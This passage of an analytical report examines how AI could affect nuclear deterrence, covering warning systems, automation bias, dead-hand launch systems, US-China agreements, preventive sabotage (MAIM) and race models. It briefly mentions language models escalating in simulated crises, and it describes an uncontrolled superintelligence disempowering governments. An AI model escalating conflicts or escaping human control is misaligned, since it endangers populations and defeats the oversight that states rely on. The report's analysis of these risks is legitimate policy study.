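Multiplying the chances of destroying each submarine can make a deterrent look safer than it is, because the attacker's failures may share a cause. Suppose an attacker finds all ten submarines by one new method, which works against either all of them or none. If it works 95 per cent of the time, the chance of destroying every submarine is 95 per cent, not 60. The average number of survivors is still half a submarine, but when the method fails, all ten are left to retaliate. If one surviving submarine would already do most of the possible harm, the prize the attacker would need drops from about 670 to about 54.

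Shared causes can also protect the defender. If a president sees one chance in ten that the enemy has fooled the whole tracking system, the chance of success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however accurate each weapon is, and the required prize cannot fall below about 112. Better sensors and missiles will not remove that doubt, because it concerns the system as a whole. Geist's deception and the impossibility of a full test both create this kind of doubt, and together they are the best reason to think that deterrence would survive large improvements in tracking.

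### How much damage is too much

Some strategists dispute the formula's assumption that all failures are equally bad. Winter-Levy described two schools of thought. The first, which includes most academics, holds that the balance of forces hardly matters once some weapons are sure to survive, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. On this view, using AI to threaten a rival's forces is both pointless and dangerous.

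American governments have long followed another approach, called damage limitation. Its supporters see a very large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and they think that being able to reduce the damage makes American threats more believable. In the formula, this approach lowers D. If retaliation did 100 units of damage instead of 1,000, the required prize at a 90 per cent chance of success would be about 12, nearly as low as in the first example, where success was almost certain. If leaders think about losses in this way, AI could therefore weaken deterrence without making a perfect strike possible. Winter-Levy thought that how much damage a country would accept was a political question that depends on the leaders and the stakes, and that it was very hard to settle in advance.

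### What its supporters concede

Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not claim that countermeasures will always arrive in time. Winter-Levy said that dangerous periods arise when AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. He cited the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines because Moscow was slow to make them quieter and to change how it used them. The US never gained the ability to disarm the Soviet Union, however.

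A window might also open without the target noticing. Rivals would see a navy filling the ocean with sensors or a government building a vast missile shield, but they might miss a program that suddenly made much better use of pictures and signals the attacker already collected. This is the most damaging of the concessions, since a state has no reason to respond to a threat it does not know about.

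Rehman is cautious about comparing AI to nuclear weapons. In 1949, American and British aircraft caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it. There is no comparable way to detect superintelligence, so a rival might develop it unobserved. Rehman adds that the atomic bomb showed its power at once, whereas technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread. His comparison counts against expecting an AI lead to work like the American nuclear monopoly, and against assuming that rivals will notice a breakthrough and adjust as they did in the Cold War.

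Even if AI improved from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, Winter-Levy would still expect some delay while armed forces tested the new systems, rewrote their plans and persuaded political leaders to act. He did not claim to know how long that would take. Lalwani said governments should prepare for such rapid progress even if they think it unlikely.

Secure arsenals would not guarantee a safe world either. States that fear for their forces, even if those forces are safe, may build more warheads, put more of them on trucks and loosen their launch rules, which raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry especially about countries with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan. They advise governments to check nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit and to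 keep lines of communication open. They also urge American officials to be careful when talking about winning a race to a decisive AI weapon, because a rival may start protecting itself long before anyone can build one.

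## The case that haste and misplaced trust in machines are the main danger

Even if every submarine stayed hidden and every launcher survived, deterrence could fail if a leader acted on a false warning or felt too rushed to check it. Imperfect software would be enough to cause this if officers trusted it too much or governments hurried to keep up with it, so people who see this as the main danger do not have to assume that one state will take a long lead in AI.

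### Warnings of attacks that never came

In 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning system, Oko, showed American missiles on their way. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors rather than an attack. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine over his own judgement. Soviet leaders would still have had to believe the report and order a launch, so nobody can say how close the two countries came to war.

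Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, points out that Oko did not use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. A warning system that did would have a further weakness. Its developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because no recordings of a large nuclear attack exist. A simulation contains only what its designers thought to include, so the program might classify a harmless event they had left out as an attack. An enemy could also feed the system false signals.

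*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), describes how a government worried that its sensors will miss a stealthy attack may install more automation before anyone has tested it properly.

Even a very good warning system would give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose an attack came once a century and the system always detected it, but also gave one false alarm a decade. Only one of the century's eleven alarms would be real, so an officer who knew nothing else should put the chance that a given alarm was real at about 9 per cent. Cutting false alarms to one a century would raise that chance only to 50 per cent. Peacetime use could not prove such a low rate, because ten years without a false alarm would still be statistically compatible with an average of one every three or four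 years.

Officers therefore need other evidence. The United States says it would rely on several independent sensors to confirm an attack. An AI program that merged all their readings into a single assessment might usually be more accurate, but one fault in it could mislead everyone at once.

### When the officer stops checking

A person monitoring an automated system is a safeguard only if that person is willing to overrule it. Horowitz cites research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Soldiers made similar errors in 2003, when false confidence in the identification system of Patriot air-defence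 missiles led to friendly fire.

Automation bias can outweigh the benefit of a better machine. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm once in ten years and officers catch 99 out of 100, so one gets past them about once in a thousand years. A new system gives a false alarm only once in fifty years, but officers trust it so much that they catch just half. One now gets through about once a century, ten times as often as before. In this invented example, testing the machine alone would wrongly suggest that the new system was safer.

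Leaders may be as vulnerable as watch officers. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect existing AI systems to inform decisions about whether to go to war. They worry that leaders will mistake a language model's fluent output for careful judgement and feel less responsible for what follows. They hold that such models only imitate reasoning, which many AI researchers would dispute. Their warning does not depend on that claim, though, since the aid in the monitoring experiment was usually right. Kimball adds that a commander under pressure might receive a list of options that omits the more creative ways to end a crisis. Researchers have also seen language models escalate in simulated crises.

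### Minutes or seconds to decide

Armed forces want AI partly because it is fast, but speed may be harmful in a nuclear crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists in Washington that February. One panellist argued that delay can calm a confrontation, because diplomacy between people is slow and leaves room for restraint. The month before the meeting, the Pentagon had adopted a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI.

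Horowitz explains how faster conventional war could put pressure on nuclear forces. A government that fears losing a war, or its leaders, before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons may prepare to launch on warning, or give officers advance authority to fire without further orders. Time pressure also makes people rely on intuition instead of deliberation.

Several states already keep or seek the option of launching on warning. Su and colleagues report that the United States has this option and that outside analysts believe Russia does too. American officials think China may be moving towards it, and a retired Chinese officer has claimed that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Some analysts think India is building the means, because it keeps missiles in sealed canisters that let crews attach the warheads beforehand. Su and colleagues add that nobody has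 yet directly linked AI to these efforts. New silos, radars and satellites explain most of them, so for now AI adds pressure to a trend that has other causes.

A conventional attack can create the same pressure even if the attacker does not want to disable a nuclear force. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike targeted the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

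Kimball cites the strike as an example of AI-guided weapons hitting nuclear-related targets. Su and colleagues also say the missiles used AI for guidance and target recognition, but their source is a commentary from a Pakistani research institute. A missile of the same speed with older guidance would have left Pakistan just as little time to respond. AI matters more if it lets more countries build accurate weapons of this kind. Su and colleagues expect that it will, and that some of those countries will not have nuclear weapons.

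### Perimeter and the automatic order

The Soviet Union feared that an American first strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, Perimeter would alert the General Staff if its sensors detected a nuclear attack. If no response came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets that carried the order to launch.

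Specialists disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say without qualification in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Moscow did, and describe authority passing to a lower-level official who operated the system. That official could have refused if he had to give the final order, but if the rockets carried a binding order, the last free decision would have been to switch the system on.

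Perimeter followed fixed rules and involved no AI. In principle it could have made a crisis safer, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. It could also have started a war if its sensors had mistaken another event for an attack while communications were down. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own, because it may have too little time to respond to an attack.

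### Horowitz on trust and confidence

Horowitz tries to explain when governments would make such mistakes with AI. He compares how well a technology works with how well people think it works, and divides its life into three periods.

| Period | What users believe | Likely result in nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | It works better than it does | Officers accept false alarms, or governments give the machine tasks it cannot do |
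| Trust gap | It works less well than it does | Officers ignore a machine that could have exposed a false alarm |
| Calibration | Roughly what it can do | Fewest errors of either kind |

In his view, excess trust is the most dangerous for strategic stability, but distrust can do harm too. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones, which probably made their army less effective. The Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, whom Su and colleagues cite, worries that officials will doubt an opaque system in an emergency, when they most need to know whether to believe it.

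Early accidents can turn excess trust in AI into distrust, and training can reduce both. Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it. Horowitz also thinks slight distrust of a good warning system may help guard against automation bias.

The scheme explains how better AI could first raise the risk of war and later lower it. But rifles stayed much the same for years, while developers replace leading AI models within months. Officers who had learned one model's limits might have to start again with the next, so their trust might never stay well calibrated for long.

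A government must be willing to take the risk of automation as well as trust the machine. Horowitz claims that states confident of their second strike will be less willing, because a faster response would help them little and an unreliable one could do them great harm. He expects states that feel highly vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. Autocrats may also be drawn to it, because they distrust their own soldiers and a machine cannot disobey for political reasons.

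Horowitz sees the greatest danger in a moderate pace of AI progress, when states are enthusiastic enough to deploy the technology but it still has serious faults. Very slow progress would keep AI out of nuclear systems, and very fast progress might make it reliable before many states relied on it.

Russia is a difficult case for Horowitz's claim about confidence. It has the world's largest nuclear stockpile, yet it has shown more interest than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including a long-range underwater vehicle called Poseidon whose progress is in dispute. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weaker conventional forces, which could make it turn to nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means a secure arsenal may not be enough to make a state cautious. He acknowledges that it is too early to make even a weak claim based on evidence.

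But if he is right about confidence, the fear of a disarming strike is closely connected to the fear of an accident. AI that only seemed able to find submarines or mobile launchers would still give the states that own them a reason to automate.

### Why the danger may be smaller

Horowitz also thinks many warnings assume governments will act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, and they test them. The American armed forces have already been slower to adopt AI because it is hard to validate. Leaders want to control escalation themselves, so they have a strong reason not to let a machine decide. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. Nuclear war plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat, so faster fighting might change less than people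 fear.

Militaries also want secure computer networks, yet still use vulnerable ones. Horowitz replies that commanders have more reason to be cautious about algorithms, because an algorithm can fail on its own, while a network may work well until someone hacks it. This is only partly convincing, because some faults will appear only in a real crisis, and the Patriot errors happened in a force that also tested its equipment.

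AI might make nuclear forces safer. Software could catch some of the mistakes people make when they are tired, angry or badly trained. A program that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to check the warning and think. That benefit would last only if they did not use the extra minutes to prepare a faster response.

The danger depends largely on what the AI is used for. Specialists convened by the Federation of American Scientists listed eight uses in nuclear forces, ranging from weapons research and maintenance to advice for the president. They considered research one of the less risky uses and decision support potentially extremely dangerous. The federation suggests starting with maintenance, limited monitoring, help with verifying agreements and searches for cyber weaknesses, but warns that the use of such tools could gradually spread to more sensitive work. Testing also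 lags, partly because AI developers know little about nuclear operations and policymakers know little about current models.

### Whether automated threats work

Governments might deliberately automate a launch to make their threats easier to believe. Threats of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate are normally hard to believe, but a leader who handed the decision to a machine could no longer back down.

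Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on more than 100 members of the British Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Everyone read about an imagined crisis in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some participants, chosen at random, read that humans controlled the weapons, and the rest read that a computer would launch them automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention. The researchers then asked whether the threat was credible and whether Britain should give way.

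Automation made members of the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would fire. It made members of Parliament 9 points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members were less sure of their estimates because the technology was new and nobody can bargain with a computer.

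The result for the public is more reliable than the result for politicians. A simple comparison between two groups of about 500 people has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. With about 50 politicians in each group, the margin would be nearly 20 points, so a 9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Small changes in belief can still matter when the possible harm is very large. If a nuclear attack would do Britain 1,000 units of harm and defending Estonia were worth 100 units, Britain should give way once it put the chance of attack above 10 per cent. Raising its estimate from 8 to 12 per cent would therefore change its decision.

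The experiment told participants that the automatic system existed, but a real government would have to prove it, which would be the hardest step. It would not show its enemies the code, in case they found a weakness, and it would have good reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think a public announcement, or intelligence gathered by the other side, might make the claim believable enough. However, most of the politicians and the public did not change their answers, and the researchers expect most leaders to reject such a dangerous step.

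### Why "a human in the loop" is not yet defined

Most proposed safeguards would keep a human in the loop, but governments have not agreed what that means. In the strict sense, a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. Su and colleagues find that states have no shared definitions of these terms or of "human control". States have also not said which steps towards a nuclear decision a person must oversee. China's term for its command network refers mainly to software, while the American term covers everything from warning to the management of forces.

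Petrov had no authority to launch a missile, so a government could automate his job and still say truthfully that humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A president who received a machine's warning and chose from a machine's list of options would still be a human in the loop, as would the official in some accounts of Perimeter.

### What governments have agreed

France, Britain, China and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons. Horowitz does not list Russia among them, although studies cited by Su and colleagues find broad support for human control among Russian experts. Pakistan joined the three Western powers and others in endorsing a 2024 document on military AI that includes the same principle.

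The best-known commitment came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At talks in Switzerland earlier in 2024, Chinese officials had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said China naturally sees American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. The Peru agreement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not warning systems or advice to leaders.

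Talks resumed after Anthropic, an American AI company, revealed a model called Mythos whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments. Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an official dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. In September they announced another exchange for November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which nearly match, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

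The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would help the two governments deal with accidents without restricting what their militaries build. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said each government would first need its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to share. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

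Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He said AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). This goes beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not say what counts as major. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a less specific account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

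On the same day, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Trump also told the leaders gathered in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. His opposition makes a wider treaty unlikely for now.

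### Proposals that go further

Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states first tell each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising. The states would then work out what human oversight requires for each nuclear task and support it with safety standards and reliability tests. This would address the gap that Petrov's case exposes, but governments would have to discuss systems they prefer to keep secret.

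In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome. According to Kimball, they urged governments to act now, with help from AI developers and researchers, to prevent the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball himself wants regular reports from military officials, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use. He also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. That would reduce haste more than keeping a human in the loop, because a person with only minutes to decide may have little choice but to trust the machine. But a country that relied on missiles in silos would have to accept that it might lose them before it could respond.

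Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on a Cold War accord that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid misunderstandings at sea. He thinks it would work best in peacetime, since outsiders cannot see how much control a machine has. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding ban on automated nuclear launch, which signatories would also write into their own laws. They accept that states might be unable to verify each other's compliance, though a public promise would give signatories more to lose by cheating. The states most worried about losing their leaders or weapons in a first strike have the strongest reason to automate, and Horowitz expects them to be the least willing to sign.

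## The case that the AI race could itself provoke an attack

A state that fears a rival's AI project could make its nuclear weapons vulnerable can ready those weapons to launch faster, but it can also attack the project. It might attack years before any submarine became easy to find, because its leaders would be acting on what they expect the rival to be able to do later. The danger exists even if Pimpale's scenario is not feasible, as long as a government with the means to attack believes it is.

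### Why a state might fight now rather than later

An attack on a rival's AI project would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. In an essay in Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually is not.

In Fearon's account, a preventive war can happen because one side cannot trust the other's promises. Suppose two evenly matched states dispute something worth 100 units, and a war would inflict losses worth 10 on each. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer to split the prize equally. But suppose one of them will soon be strong enough to win nine wars out of ten. It would then expect 80 from fighting, so it would leave the other at most 20. The declining state attacks because it expects 40 from fighting now and at most 20 if it waits.

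The rising state could promise to keep the equal split, but it would have no reason to honour the promise once it was strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. If the declining state's chance of winning is p now and q later, the prize is worth V, and war costs the two sides c₁ and c₂, a preventive war pays when:

(p − q)V > c₁ + c₂

In the example, the left side is 40 and the right side is 20. Speed matters because a slow shift gives the two states time to adjust. If the same change took four years, they could renegotiate each year while the declining state could still threaten the other.

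The attacker's expected losses, c₁, matter as much. If the victim could answer with nuclear weapons, c₁ might be 1,000, and no ordinary prize would justify the attack. Quiet sabotage would bring the attacker very small losses, so even a modest shift in power could make it attractive, as long as the victim does not respond with war. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect sabotage of data centres than invasion.

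Mueller cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. But he also thinks they might be content to let the Americans get there first, planning to steal the research and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would be counterproductive. A state that already had AGI might also attack to keep its advantage.

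### Goldstein and Salib's two possibilities

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than who wins the AI race. They consider both the case where deterrence survives and the case where it does not.

If nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, though it could win more proxy wars and might start more of them. If America lost the race, it could no longer police the globe or credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still defend its own territory.

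If AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger, including the leading state. That state might attack before its rivals acquired AGI. States that feared this might spread launch authority among more people, or build dead-hand systems that fire unless someone regularly cancels the launch. A weak state might even threaten to cause a nuclear winter, a climate collapse that would harm every country, by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own soil, where no missile defence could stop it.

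Goldstein and Salib do not know which possibility is right and call for better analysis. Leaders would not know either, and might have to act before finding out.

Mueller thinks decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is coming or what it will do. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides some evidence of how such beliefs affect policy. It reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Because advice in an exercise has no real consequences, these results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

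Two other contributors to the collection disagree about whether a faster race would make such fears worse. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to winning, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes companies and countries careless about safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but governments are least likely to be open when they expect the winner to dominate.

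### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the temptation to attack could be a source of stability. They introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage.

Any state able to sabotage a rival's AI project can threaten to do so, with means ranging from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The clearest justification for sabotage is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement, each generation designing the next.

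In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Adam Khoja restated the reasoning. They argue that recursive self-improvement by AI could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. The leading state might use superintelligence to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Because of the same commitment problem, rivals could not rely on assurances that it would use the technology peacefully.

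States also have the means to interfere with a rival's AI projects. Advanced AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily, companies protect their secrets poorly, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja reason that if every state knows its rivals can wreck a bid for dominance, none has much to gain from making one.

Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this default condition, in which states may attack without warning or agreed rules, from a more stable arrangement that states would have to build. States would explain which activities they would not tolerate and agree on a ladder of responses, from mild to severe. They would avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout, and would later add inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would last for some years, until one that is easier to verify could replace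 it.

| | Nuclear retaliation | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | an attack | a bid for dominance in AI |
| Timing | after the attack | before the project succeeds |
| Target of the response | the attacker's country | the rival's AI project |
| What must stay vulnerable | each side's cities | each side's AI projects |
| Need to know who attacked | yes | no, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call this pre-emption, but in the usual sense of the terms it is prevention. The comparison is awkward for a theory of mutual deterrence because Iran, unlike China and Russia, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

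### Would anyone see the danger in time?

Jason Ross Arnold objects that states cannot easily observe a rival's progress, and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. They expect intelligence agencies to watch AI projects routinely, and think inspections could eventually work better than spying.

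The reply is fair about blame, but preventive sabotage still depends on a forecast, whereas nuclear retaliation can wait for an explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that poor visibility could plausibly push states into early or mistaken escalation.

David Abecassis also worried that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections, and that if not, states could agree on an earlier limit. Months might be enough for a state that had already prepared its sabotage, but not for one that first had to work out what was happening. An earlier limit would give states more time but also forbid more of the research that companies want to do.

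### Where would the line be?

Several critics said that MAIM lacks red lines, meaning clear thresholds that would provoke sabotage if crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja offer the recursion as one, but deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to narrow the uncertainty by talking and, if talks fail, by using mild sabotage as a warning.

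Vagueness can deter, as Mueller also argues, because a precise line lets an opponent go right up to it. But the power grid is a weak comparison. Everyone would notice if it failed, while a laboratory can hand over its research to AI gradually, with people still approving some of the steps. Two governments could honestly disagree about whether a laboratory had crossed the line. The state doing the research would also have good reason to keep a few people nominally in charge.

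### Would sabotage stay small?

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all writing for RAND, warned that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early and start a wider conflict. They called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They predict that norms would change as governments understood the stakes, and that an agreed ladder of responses would make escalation less likely than an unregulated race would. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

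This answer depends on the victim agreeing. A government that regards its AI programme as ordinary commerce, or as protection against a dangerous rival, would see a missile strike on a data centre as an attack on its territory. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons do much to discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. He is sure that some smaller attacks would carry little risk of a nuclear response, but nobody, perhaps not even the victim, can say in advance how large an attack would have to be to provoke one.

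Secret sabotage might limit escalation by making retaliation harder, and Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM works whether or not anyone can trace the sabotage. But this is hard to reconcile with their ladder of responses, which requires the target to know who sent the warning and why. An unexplained failure would be a poor way to negotiate if it could have been caused by a fault, a criminal or any of several governments.

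### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman and his colleagues also doubted that MAIM could produce a stable outcome. A state would lose its AI programme whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well continue. If a government valued dominance at 1,000 units and the project cost 10, any chance above 1 per cent of escaping sabotage would make the attempt worthwhile. Nuclear deterrence does not have this weakness, because the attacker risks losing far more than its missiles.

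Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to build superintelligence. The government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. It might also choose a less threatening method than a recursion. If it ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

These benefits are real, but most of them amount to delay. To change the calculation above, the threat would have to put at risk something more valuable than the AI project. It would then look more like ordinary retaliation, with all the dangers of escalation that MAIM was supposed to control. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning of what states might do to each other than as a way to keep the peace.

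### What the formal models assume

Economists and strategists have modelled parts of this problem as games. Tan, whose formula for a nuclear first strike appeared earlier, uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before a rival does, not attacking the rival. In Tan's model, two states compete for a prize worth V. The leading state pays a cost I to deploy, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a catastrophe and lose D each. The loser of the race gets a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

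The catastrophe hurts a state equally whether it leads or follows, so it drops out of the choice between the two. A state prefers to deploy first once the prize exceeds:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

But deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which each state rushes to deploy an AI system that it expects to do more harm than good. With a deployment cost of 10, an even chance that the system is safe, a loss of 1,000 in a catastrophe and no prize for the loser of the race, the region runs from 20 to 1,020. A worse catastrophe widens the region but does not slow either state down. A state that thinks its safety work is better than its rival's has even more reason to hurry.

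Tan's main remedies are a separate penalty for whoever deploys an unsafe system and a sharing of the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 49.5 per cent of the prize for the race to stop causing premature deployment, so a token share would achieve little. Inspections would help while both states were far from AGI, but near the end they could set off a sprint by showing the weaker state that it was about to lose.

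The result relies on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy at once. If there were an even chance that the rival would also hold back, and nothing happened if both did, the first threshold in the example would rise from 20 to 520, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan gives this as the reason an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result. In that model, the states choose before the race begins, and restraint can last if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

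*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, first models the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes the growing shared risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

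Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will prevent a bid for dominance, but in Root's equilibrium both players adopt sabotage as policy and end up poorer. Shared danger can encourage cooperation in Root's game but has no effect on Tan's race. Neither model can settle what governments would do, because the outcome follows from the payoffs that the modeller chose. The models are more useful for showing which beliefs would make restraint possible, above all the belief that a rival will hold back too.

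### Preparing to lose the race safely

A state that could live with a rival's success would have less reason to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a policy on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter the military capabilities that AI might give an adversary. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, rather than to win or slow it.

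Resilience has an advantage over MAIM because Washington could start without Beijing's consent and without knowing how close China is to AGI. Mueller's earlier essay explains that protection costs money before anyone attacks, security measures slow research, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Resilience also conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. A data centre that could survive sabotage might reassure its owner but alarm everyone else. Resilience is less threatening if it protects power supplies, armed forces and the wider economy than if it makes one secret project impossible to stop.

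In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Mueller also counts reassurance as a way to deter an attack, because a government compares attacking with what it expects to happen if it does nothing. Transparency or an agreement to share technology could make doing nothing look better, though he thinks it would be ambitious to hope that Beijing would welcome American leadership in AI.

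Brundage argues against racing itself. He wants countries to agree on minimum standards for safety and security, ways to check that everyone follows them, and strong incentives to comply. This would address the carelessness he sees in competition, but governments that expected the winner to take everything would still be tempted to cheat.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Most of these arguments depend on how much the winner would gain. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a small lead could grow. Once one side had automated AI research, it could improve its systems faster, interfere with its rivals' work and build an economic and then a military advantage. If that is right, the shift in power would be large and fast, promises would mean little, and even a risky attack might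 look better than waiting. But the paper also points out that an uncontrolled superintelligence could disempower both the United States and China. A rival could not protect itself from that by stealing the leader's work, but it might by stopping that work.

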